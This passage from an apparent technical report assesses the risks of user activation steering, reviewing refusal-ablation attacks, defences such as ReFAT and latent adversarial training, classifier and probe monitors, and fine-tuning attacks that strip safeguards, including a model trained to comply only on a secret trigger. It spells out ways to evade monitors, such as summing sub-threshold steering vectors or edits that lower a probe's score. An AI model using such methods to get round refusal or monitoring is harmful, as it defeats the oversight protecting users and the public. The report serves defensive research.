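Schwinn and Geisler did not repeat the refusal-vector attack, so their work does not challenge the low rates in that column. But *INSEP* (2026) describes a later attack that breaks Representation Rerouting by using several directions, although a single standard direction fails. A steering interface that lets users combine vectors would therefore be riskier for a model trained with Representation Rerouting than one that accepts only a single vector.

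General ability fell slightly. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation out of 10, Mistral dropped from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama-3 from 8.05 to 8.00. False refusals on real user conversations rose more noticeably, from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama-3.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training makes the attack part of the training process. For each harmful request, a search finds a change δ to the residual stream that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible, subject to

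‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the size limit. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses even with δ added. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, apply such changes at several layers, each with its own limit.

They tested jailbreak resistance only with text attacks. In Llama-3 8B, training reduced the success rate of an attack that writes the start of the model's answer for it from 48.8% to 6.8%. The success rate of another attack, which adds optimised nonsense text, fell from 19.7% to 0.9%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, though its MMLU score dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%. The gains in resistance also include the effect of similar training on the input embeddings.

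When Yu and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in the Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, it gave harmful answers 45.0% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the original Llama-3. Training against a general search for harmful activations had therefore given little protection against this specific, well-known edit.

The size limit may be part of the explanation. Suppose a harmful request produces h = (5, 2), the model refuses whenever the first coordinate is above 3, and training allows changes up to length 3. The search can reduce the first coordinate to 2, so the model learns to refuse at that value. Ablation reduces it to 0, which training never covered. Sheshadri and colleagues also changed activations only while the model read the prompt, and an edit that continues while the model answers has more chances to interfere. Neither study tests these explanations.

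Abbas and Petrova (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that latent adversarial training made Llama-2 7B more resistant to refusal vectors taken from other models but more vulnerable to vectors computed from its own activations. The training had concentrated refusal in fewer directions, which made attacks on those directions more effective.

The training could therefore help a provider whose users must bring vectors from an open model, but it could be counterproductive on a service like Aleph Alpha's, where the vectors come from the hosted model's own activations.

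### Learning to refuse without the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues trained against ablation directly. Their method, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction during some of the training on harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse anyway. The direction changes as the weights change, so the method recalculates it every few steps. The model also trains on harmless requests without ablation, to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

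For the test, the researchers used a slightly different form of ablation. They set the refusal component to its average for harmless requests rather than to zero, because zero can be an unusual value that damages the model's output. If that average is 1 in the toy example, (5, 2) becomes (1, 2) instead of (0, 2).

The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer under this edit, averaged over three automatic judges. The requests came from two public sets, HarmBench and AdvBench.

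| Training | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.3% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| More refusal training | 50.8% | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| Training on optimised text attacks | 43.9% | 44.6% | Not tested |
| Training on altered input embeddings | 36.5% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 45.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | 21.1% | 18.8% |

Ablation accounts for only part of the remaining failures. The ReFAT version of Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests without any attack, and ablation added only about 3 percentage points. It added 15 points in Mistral and 14 in Gemma.

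MMLU scores changed by less than one point in all three models. The share of harmless XSTest questions that Mistral answered fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, but more refusal training without ablation had the same effect. For the other two models, this share changed by half a point or less. ReFAT needed about 50% more forward passes (runs of the model) than ordinary refusal training, and roughly a tenth of the compute of latent adversarial training.

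Example answers suggest the training made refusal less dependent on the opening words. When asked about identity theft under ablation, both the original Llama-3 and the ReFAT version began with a cheerful remark, but the original then gave instructions while the ReFAT version declined. This is encouraging because Xiong and colleagues traced much of the harm from steering to its effect on the first few tokens.

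The test still favours ReFAT because it uses nearly the same edit as the training. Yu and colleagues argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible change to the activations, but they compared it with only 99 random directions, and in such a large space nearly all random directions will miss the ones that matter most. The ReFAT experiments also don't include any of the perpendicular refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

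### Spreading refusal out, or hiding it

Later defences try to make refusal harder to remove by spreading it across more places. Their developers mostly test them against abliteration, which makes directional ablation permanent by editing the weights. This edit affects every token, as a steering service often would, so the results are also relevant to hosted models.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes DeepRefusal, which removes the refusal direction at random during fine-tuning so that the model learns to rebuild its refusal. Unlike ReFAT, it calculates the direction once, before training, because directions recalculated during training proved unstable. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), which reviews several of these defences, reports that this kind of training reduces attack success by about 95%.

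*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trains models on extended refusals, which spread the refusal signal over more tokens. The researchers then calculated new refusal directions from the retrained models and removed those, which is a fairer test than reusing the old directions. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, refusals fell by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) concludes that training on refusals with diverse openings can also weaken ablation, by spreading refusal over more directions.

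*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) develops this idea most systematically. The researchers find a model's refusal direction, switch it off, and train the model to refuse without it. They then find the new direction, switch off both, and repeat. In the earlier two-component example, losing either component would no longer disable refusal, though losing both still would. A provider could strengthen this protection by limiting how many directions a user may edit at once.

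Other defences are meant to stop attackers from finding the refusal direction. *INSEP* trains a model so that the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests separates the two less clearly. An attacker who subtracts the averages then gets a poorer refusal direction. This could hinder a user who builds vectors from example sentences, but probably not one who tries random vectors and keeps whatever works. Providers would also need to check whether the training weakens any activation probes they use, since a probe for harmful requests relies on the same kind of separation.

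*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) edits the weights to disguise the refusal signal and adjusts later parts of the model to compensate. In Llama-3 8B, refusal after abliteration improved by only 2.16 points, and the MMLU score fell by less than half a point. In Gemma-2 9B, refusal improved by 14.70 points, with a larger loss of ability, but the model produced about as much harmful output as before.

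Some defences against text attacks may create a new target for steering. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to resist jailbreaks and compared its activations with those of the original model. The average difference was a direction that controlled the new resistance. Subtracting it gradually made the defended model comply again. Adding it to the original model made that model refuse jailbreaks, with few false refusals at moderate strength and about 21% at the strongest setting. A provider that relies on such training would also have to restrict steering along the new direction.

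Published success rates for these defences are hard to compare because an attacker can usually choose among many edits, and a defence that stops one standard edit can still offer almost no protection against someone who tries a hundred. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites an experiment on Llama-3.1 8B in which researchers tried 96 single-layer versions of abliteration and kept the best. That version succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against models with defences designed to resist fine-tuning, compared with 99% against the undefended model.

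### How large a change, and how useful an answer

A provider that caps steering strength needs to know the smallest edit that disables refusal and the size at which the model's answers become useless. Measuring an attack's success rate at only one strength doesn't give either number. If refusal fails at length 2 and answers become useless at length 6, an attacker can use any edit between those lengths to get useful answers to requests the model would otherwise refuse. A cap below 2 would prevent this. If training raised the length at which refusal fails from 2 to 5, the provider could raise the cap.

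Schwinn and colleagues say they didn't study how the size of a change relates to a model's robustness. Che and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues limited the size, but a limit chosen for one model and layer doesn't carry over to another because typical activation lengths differ. The size that weakens refusal may be far below the size that damages general ability, since Korznikov and colleagues' large random vectors weakened refusal in Llama 3.1 8B with almost no loss of general ability.

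The usefulness of an answer is harder to measure. Suppose an attack on 100 harmful requests produces 20 refusals, 30 incoherent answers and 50 fluent ones, and only 25 of the fluent answers contain accurate, usable help. The attack success rate is 80% if researchers count every response that isn't a refusal, 50% if they count only fluent answers, and 25% if they count only accurate, usable ones.

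The choice between counting refusals and judging harmful content matters especially for circuit breakers, which are supposed to produce incoherent text. Each incoherent answer would count as a successful attack if the measure is missing refusals, but as a successful defence if the measure is harmful content. Truong's result on Gemma-2 shows the opposite problem, since counting only refusals would have made the model look safer.

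Most of these studies use judges that look for harmful content, which is better than searching for words such as "sorry". *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites figures for agreement with human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keyword matching scored 0.37, a specialised safety classifier 0.61, and fine-tuned language-model judges about 0.81. On unmodified models, keyword matching can do nearly as well as a strong judge, so its errors may become serious only after an edit.

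Even a good automatic judge can be wrong in a particular setting. Sheshadri and colleagues checked answers by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks their judge marked as successful had failed. Their defended models may therefore be safer than the published attack success rates suggest.

Few of these tests check whether the harmful information is correct. Schwinn and colleagues found that the attacked models' answers were fluent, and more toxic in three of the four models, but they didn't assess accuracy. The unlearning tests by Che and colleagues come closer to measuring dangerous knowledge because each question has a right answer. However, choosing among four options is much easier than writing a working plan. *TamperBench* (2026) combines a score for harmful answers with a separate test of general ability, so it can at least show whether an attack that removed a model's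 refusals also made it less capable.

### Testing a closed model

None of the studies above reports an activation attack on a frontier model whose weights are private. Most of the figures come from open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Outsiders couldn't run the same search on a closed model without access to its gradients, but its developer could.

Che and colleagues recommend that developers test refusal by attacking a model's activations, for the same reason that engineers test a building under more weight than it will have to bear. They add that Meta described no such attacks in its published accounts of safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3, even though it was about to release the weights.

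A developer planning a steering interface could make the test more realistic by searching only the edits it intends to allow. For a menu of 29 features, the search would adjust 29 strengths within the permitted range. This could reveal dangerous combinations without testing each one separately. Finding none would be limited evidence of safety, since Zou and colleagues' own search succeeded on fewer than 10% of requests against a model that a better search broke every time.

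## Text classifiers behind a model whose activations users can edit

Even a well-trained model may stop refusing under an edit that nobody tried in advance. As a backstop, a provider can add a classifier that can block harmful text even when the model doesn't refuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already run such classifiers on closed models, so most of the evidence comes from tests on closed models. In all of the tests, however, users could only send text and could not steer the model.

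### From written rules to training data

Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), is the best documented. It starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for which content to allow or block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals. The list of permitted subjects is essential for keeping false refusals down.

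A language model with no refusal training then writes requests in every category and answers to them. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by applying known jailbreak techniques. They have another model invent new attacks, and they also add ordinary harmless conversations. To cover a different kind of harm, a developer can change the rules and generate new data.

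The team used the data to fine-tune two more language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the answer there. Apart from a regularising term, training minimises

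BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, p_T)

where p_t is the estimate after t tokens and y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −log p_t for harmful answers and −log(1 − p_t) for harmless ones. Because every token counts, the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer as early as it can.

### The 2025 results

Anthropic tested two versions. The first was a prototype, which human red-teamers attacked to find weaknesses. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. They had ten target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a successful report.

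About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on the task. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, and none matched that model's detail on more than five. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which would make it unusable as a product.

One reported attack seemed to succeed, but Anthropic found that a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the answer. A steering interface would add more software around the model, and so more chances for errors like this.

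The second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. Anthropic ran automated tests on it, using jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons with techniques missing from the training data. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of the attempts succeeded with refusal training alone, and fewer than 5% succeeded with the classifiers added. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, with a more noticeable rise for chemistry questions, and running the model took 23.7% more compute.

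The best-known results come from different systems. Human attackers spent thousands of hours on the prototype, but the low refusal rate came from its successor. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

The 86% figure also indicates how much steering could add. The automated test included only attempts that worked on a model with no refusal training, so Claude's refusals had stopped 14% of them. Removing refusal altogether could have raised the success rate against the guarded system by at most 14 percentage points, and by that much only if the classifiers missed everything refusal had caught.

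A sample of the prompts that human red-teamers wrote to get past safeguards shows a similar pattern. About 16% succeeded against a model with no refusal training and 14% against ordinary Claude. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Refusal stops a much larger share of plain harmful requests, but those should also be the easiest for a classifier to recognise.

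### Reading the whole exchange, and the model's activations

Some answers look harmless to a classifier that reads them without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the prompt. This takes 50% more compute because a larger model reads the output.

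A text classifier that uses less compute screens all traffic first and passes suspicious conversations, about 10% of traffic, to the more accurate classifier. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, so the first classifier can be oversensitive without annoying users.

The final version uses an activation probe as the first stage. The guarded model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds little more than a weighted sum for each token:

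p_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

Here h_t contains the activations from all layers at token t, w and b are learned, and σ turns the score into a probability. For an open model with 27 billion weights, the team calculates that this probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights would take about 8 billion. Anthropic had already reported that reusing a model's own computation could make monitoring use much less compute with little loss of accuracy.

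Two changes to the training made the probe more reliable. The researchers averaged its raw score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token would not cause a whole answer to be flagged. They also gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Harmful conversations often begin harmlessly, and without this weighting the probe would learn to flag harmless openings.

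On about 7,000 stored red-teaming conversations, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged more harmless science requests. The probe and the text classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the production system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the decision then depends on both raw scores:

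z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_text

The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Compute cost, relative to the first system | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
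| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is impressive, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities that the difference could be due to chance. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce three to four vulnerabilities on average. If each query were an independent attempt, the red-teamers would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. More encouragingly, they found no universal jailbreak for the production system in about 1,700 hours.

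Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The table gives a fairer comparison, in which the rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%. Both systems that relied only on exchange classifiers had refusal rates below 0.050%.

### Monitors at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers on two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. If a classifier predicts harmful content, the service pauses the answer until a separate check either blocks or resumes it. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ.

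All three models also have a two-stage monitor. Fast classifiers detect whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether to block the response. On a deliberately difficult test set, the monitor caught 94.8% of risky biology cases and 80.6% of risky cybersecurity cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same design for the company's next flagship model.

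Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that read activations from a single layer near the middle of the model, and only on the user's input. The best probes performed about as well as a separate Gemini model prompted as a classifier. Using that model for the 8% of cases where the probe's result was inconclusive gave a lower error rate than using either alone.

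Published tests show that skilled attackers can still get past monitors like these with text alone. Anthropic responded with the exchange classifier. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute reported, though the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt, and recommend combining probes with other measures, such as action against individual users.

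### What steering changes for a text classifier

If the classifier runs as a separate model and the server applies a user's activation edits only to the main model, those edits don't directly change the classifier's activations. The user can still affect what the classifier reads.

A user can make part of a request through steering instead of the prompt. In Anthropic's scam-email experiment, the prompt already asked for money, but a user might be able to steer a similar feature while prompting for a more innocent email. An input classifier would then have little to flag, and the output classifier would have to catch the harm. An exchange classifier would evaluate the answer alongside a prompt that only partly explains it. This scenario is an inference and has not been tested. A provider could give the classifier a description of the user's edit, but that remedy is also untested.

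Steering might also produce answers unlike the classifier's training examples, which came from unsteered models. Goodfire's pirate feature completely changed a model's style but left most of its facts correct. A classifier trained on translations and paraphrases may handle such a change, but none of the papers above tests this. A provider could prepare by adapting Anthropic's method to generate some of the training answers with steering switched on.

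Many studies of open models used automatic judges to score steered answers, which is some indirect evidence that harmful content remains recognisable under steering. But the human check of Korznikov and colleagues' judge measured only false alarms, and a provider needs to know how many harmful answers a judge misses.

Steering could also give a skilled attacker more useful answers. A text jailbreak has to get past both the model's refusal and the classifier, and disguising the request to do so can make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. If steering removed refusal, the prompt would only have to get past the classifier, so a simpler disguise might be enough and the model might lose less of its ability. The size of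 this effect is unknown.

### Where to put a probe

An activation probe is more vulnerable to a user's edits than a text classifier because it reads the activations being edited. Adding m·v to the activations changes the probe's raw score by m(w·v), where w is the vector of the probe's weights at the edited layer.

Suppose the probe in the toy example averages the two coordinates, subtracts 2, and flags any result above zero. A harmful request with h = (5, 2) scores 1.5. If the user ablates the refusal direction, the activations become (0, 2) and the score falls to −1. The probe no longer flags the request, even though the user was trying only to disable refusal.

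Real probes may do better against that edit if they rely on the separate harm direction that Zhao and colleagues found in open models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports testing its probes on edited activations.

Anthropic's production design would be a poor choice for a steerable model, because the text classifier reads only what the probe passes on. A user whose edit lowered the probe's score enough would avoid both checks. Even when the probe passes a conversation on, its score has more weight than the classifier's. Raw scores of −6 from the probe and +4 from the classifier combine to −1.5, which would let the answer through if the threshold were zero. A provider could return to two text classifiers in sequence, but by Anthropic's figures that takes about eight times as much compute. OpenAI's design seems safer in this respect, because a flag from any first-stage classifier sends the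 conversation to the reasoning model.

One solution is to probe a layer before the edit. In a transformer, each layer depends only on the layers below it, at the current token and earlier ones. So if the service adds the user's vector at layer 20, layers 1 to 19 have exactly the same activations as in an unedited model reading the same text.

A probe placed below the edited layer has fewer layers to read, and Cunningham and colleagues found that using fewer layers consistently let more attacks through. But Google's probes did well with a single middle layer, so reading part of a model can be enough. Nobody in these studies combined a lower-layer probe with steering above it. The provider would also have to keep users from steering the lower layers.

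Alternatively, the provider could extend the unedited run described earlier by having the unedited copy of the model read the finished answer as well as the request. The probe could then use every layer. Cunningham and colleagues ran a similar test on stored conversations, but the text came from unsteered models. The main drawback is cost. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost of a service. The extra cost could be lower for a steering service, because the provider needs the copy only for steered requests and can reuse the activations from the layers below the edit. If the edit is halfway up the model, the second run needs only the upper half.

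The service would also have to delay each answer until the copy had processed it, or run the copy a few tokens behind the output.

Both placements keep the user's edit out of the probe's activations, but the probe can still receive unusual text, which can cause it to miss attacks. In Google's results, a simple probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks inside very long ones, while a redesigned probe missed 3%. Steered text might be just as unfamiliar to a probe, so a provider would have to test the probe on it directly.

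### Harms outside the classifiers' scope

Anthropic trained these classifiers to stop help with CBRN weapons. OpenAI's two-stage monitor covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and Google's study covers only cybersecurity. None of these monitors is designed to catch ordinary fraud, harassment or hate speech. If a user disables refusal through steering, there may be no other automatic barrier to requests on those subjects. The scam email that Claude wrote under steering, for example, is outside the scope of a CBRN classifier.

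Concentrating on the worst harms is reasonable, but the standard of success for those harms doesn't apply to smaller ones. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because someone trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions. Their system can therefore succeed even if it occasionally lets a harmful answer through. But an attacker who wants a phishing email or a blackmail message may need only one answer.

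A developer could write rules for more subjects, but some are hard to separate from legitimate use. Kramár and colleagues note that cyberattack requests closely resemble the work of people defending computer systems, which may be one reason OpenAI's monitor caught fewer cybersecurity cases than biology cases. False refusals also add up, so ten classifiers that each wrongly refused a different 0.05% of traffic would together refuse 0.5%.

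Those drawbacks would matter less if the provider applied the broader classifiers only to steered requests, which would probably be a small share of traffic. OpenAI already makes GPT-6 Astra refuse more requests from higher-risk accounts. On a steerable model, a separate classifier would have to block those additional requests, since users might be able to steer the model out of refusing them.

### Estimating the remaining risk

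OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, so refusal failed on 41%. The monitor for the GPT-5.6 models missed 19.4% of the risky cybersecurity cases in its own test. These OpenAI figures only roughly illustrate how much a classifier leaves uncovered, because they come from different test sets and neither test involved steering.

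Multiplying the two rates gives

0.41 × 0.194 ≈ 0.08

or about 80 out of every 1,000 harmful requests. This assumes that the classifier misses the same share of the requests that get past refusal as of all harmful requests. The correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(refusal fails) × P(classifier misses, given that refusal fails)

and the last term could be much higher or lower than 0.194. Of the 1,000 requests, refusal fails on 410 and the classifier misses 194. If the wording that misleads the model also misleads the classifier, all 194 might be among the 410. If the classifier's misses are all requests that the model refuses anyway, nothing gets through.

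| How the failures overlap | Harmful requests answered, refusal working normally | Harmful requests answered, refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 194 |
| As expected by chance | 80 | 194 |
| As much as possible | 194 | 194 |

Once a user has disabled refusal, every request that the classifier misses gets an answer, including those the model would have refused. Developers generally want their safeguards to fail on different requests. OpenAI, for instance, trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is good practice for an ordinary service, but on a steerable one, the better the two safeguards complement each other, the more protection a user removes by disabling refusal.

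Better refusal training has the same effect. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the cybersecurity jailbreak tests. If its monitor also missed 19.4% of harmful requests, and the failures were independent, about 1.6% would get through. Disabling refusal would raise that to 19.4%, about twelve times as many, compared with slightly more than twice as many for GPT-5.6 Sol. All of these estimates assume that steering doesn't change the classifier's miss rate. If steered answers were unfamiliar enough to the classifier to double that rate, 388 of the 1,000 requests would get through.

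Independence also matters when a harmful project takes several steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the value of their classifiers with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Under their stated assumption that the steps are independent, the chance of getting all the answers in a ten-step project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But a steering edit that disables refusal can stay in place for all ten steps, and a disguise that gets one answer past the classifier may work on the others too. If success at one step guaranteed success at the rest, the chance of getting every answer would be 60%.

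## Fine-tuning services as a precedent

Anthropic's steering beta left almost no public record, but customers have been fine-tuning closed models for years. OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. The customer uploads example conversations, and the provider trains a version of the model on them. The customer uses that version through the provider's servers but never receives its weights.

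Fine-tuning changes weights and steering changes activations, but both let a customer alter behaviour that the provider wants to keep. Given prompts x₁, …, x_n and the answers a₁, …, a_n that the customer wants, training looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

−log p(a₁ | x₁; θ + Δθ) − … − log p(a_n | x_n; θ + Δθ)

Fine-tuning trains the model to make the customer's example answers as probable as possible. Unless the examples include refusals, nothing in the training objective preserves the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

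### Ten examples in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and the open-weight Llama-2 7B directly. They sent each model 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

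| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2 7B, before | Llama-2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The starting rates differ between rows because the researchers used a different system prompt with each kind of data.

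Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The tuned model also complied with kinds of requests that were not in the training data. In a policy brief on the same experiments, Stanford HAI (2024) concludes that tuning had removed the model's safeguards rather than taught it new harmful behaviour. The tuned models could still do ordinary tasks well.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and OpenAI has since changed its training methods and its checks, so these rates are weak evidence of what would happen today. They do show that outsiders once disabled most of a closed commercial model's refusals through a customisation service its provider offered. Customers controlled only the training data and the number of training passes over it.

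Fine-tuning on the harmless data did less damage, but the effect was still much larger than the average shift from unrelated steering vectors on plain requests. Safety fell most consistently for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, but random steering of Llama 3.1 8B almost never broke refusals about economic harm. A provider therefore can't assume that the subjects weakened by fine-tuning are also the ones weakened by steering.

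Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 on the Alpaca dataset with different training settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batch sizes generally made the model less safe. OpenAI didn't let customers adjust either setting, a restriction comparable to a cap on steering strength.

### Screening what the customer sends

OpenAI was already screening training data in 2023, but to the researchers' knowledge none of their harmful examples triggered its checks. In a sample of 100 of these examples, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the instructions and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, using the researchers' scoring instructions, gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score. Better screening could therefore have stopped the crudest version of the attack.

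When Microsoft opened OpenAI's GPT-4 to fine-tuning on its cloud service, it described checks intended in part to keep "bad actors" from adapting powerful models for malicious purposes. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* explains that the service scans training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds anything above a set severity, the training job fails, and the customer learns which categories caused the failure. None of the four categories specifically covers fraud or malware, two of the subjects on which harmless data weakened refusal most consistently.

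Adding more categories would not fully solve the problem. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards even when every training example looks harmless.

A provider that checks steering vectors one at a time can run into something similar. Suppose it rejects any vector whose cosine similarity to the refusal direction is below −0.10, much like the rule that Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested. A user submits ten vectors of equal length, each with a similarity of −0.09, whose remaining parts are at right angles to one another. All ten pass. If the user adds them at equal strength, the similarity of the total is

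−0.9 / √(0.9² + 10 · (1 − 0.09²)) ≈ −0.27

Steering vectors at the same layer add up, so the provider can prevent this by checking their sum. A projection filter applied to the sum would remove its entire component along the refusal direction. Training examples can't be summed this way, and their combined effect appears only after the provider has trained the model. But the steering check covers only the directions the provider knows about. A sum that passes may still weaken refusal in some other way, which the provider can detect only by testing the model's behavior.

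### Testing the finished model

Both companies run such a test on fine-tuned models. Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks its deployment if the model gives harmful answers too often. The thresholds are fixed, and customers can't loosen them by changing their own content filters.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a safety test of fine-tuned models in 13 categories, including advice on illegal acts, hate, self-harm and violence. OpenAI blocks a model that fails too often in any one category. It records the results with the training job, so the customer can see which categories failed and add better examples. The same feedback could help an attacker adjust a dataset until the model passes.

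Neither company's documentation gives the thresholds as numbers or reports how many unsafe models the tests miss. The tests can also fail safe models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer training a model to plan data analysis reported that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one with all the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from recurring. A provider that tests steering settings would also need a way to handle such complaints.

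The provider also has to test every version that customers can run. Microsoft lets customers pause a training job and use the partly trained model, but only after that model passes a safety evaluation. A steering strength slider raises the same issue, because each position amounts to a slightly different model. Testing only the highest setting isn't enough, because a middle setting can be the most harmful, as it was in the emergent misalignment experiments.

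Qi and colleagues showed that a tuned model can pass a standard test and still be unsafe. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a secret trigger. The share of its answers to test requests that received the highest harmfulness score rose from 4.2% without the trigger to 63.3% with it.

A fixed steering vector is probably harder to use for this trick, because it makes the same change to every request and contains only a few thousand numbers, whereas fine-tuning can adjust billions of weights. A vector can still pass a short test if it weakens refusal on only a few requests, as many of the features tested by Korznikov and colleagues did. An interface that runs the customer's own code would be harder to test, because the code could apply edits selectively.

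The provider can also add refusals to the customer's training data. When the researchers mixed 100 such examples with the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0%, down from 91.8% without them. With Alpaca, 500 safety examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. All these rates were still well above the original model's. AlphaSteer similarly steers the model toward refusal on harmful requests while leaving the customer's own edit in place.

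### Which services remain

OpenAI is withdrawing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start doing so from 7 May 2026. On 2 July, OpenAI also closed training to organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, a date unchanged in a later edition of the schedule. Existing tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models. For tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the planned date is 23 October 2026.

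OpenAI gave no safety reason for the withdrawal in its notice, so it would be a mistake to cite the withdrawal as evidence that the checks failed or that a provider can't offer customisation safely.

Microsoft is keeping its fine-tuning service open for longer. In a February 2026 post on the company's blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) wrote that hundreds of customers had processed trillions of tokens with tuned versions of these two models. Under the schedule Microsoft had published by June, existing customers can keep training GPT-4o until at least 1 April 2027 and GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April. For everyone else, training ends when Microsoft retires the base model, which it planned to do on 1 October 2026 for GPT-4o and 14 October for GPT-4.1. Customers may run their tuned versions for about a year after those dates.

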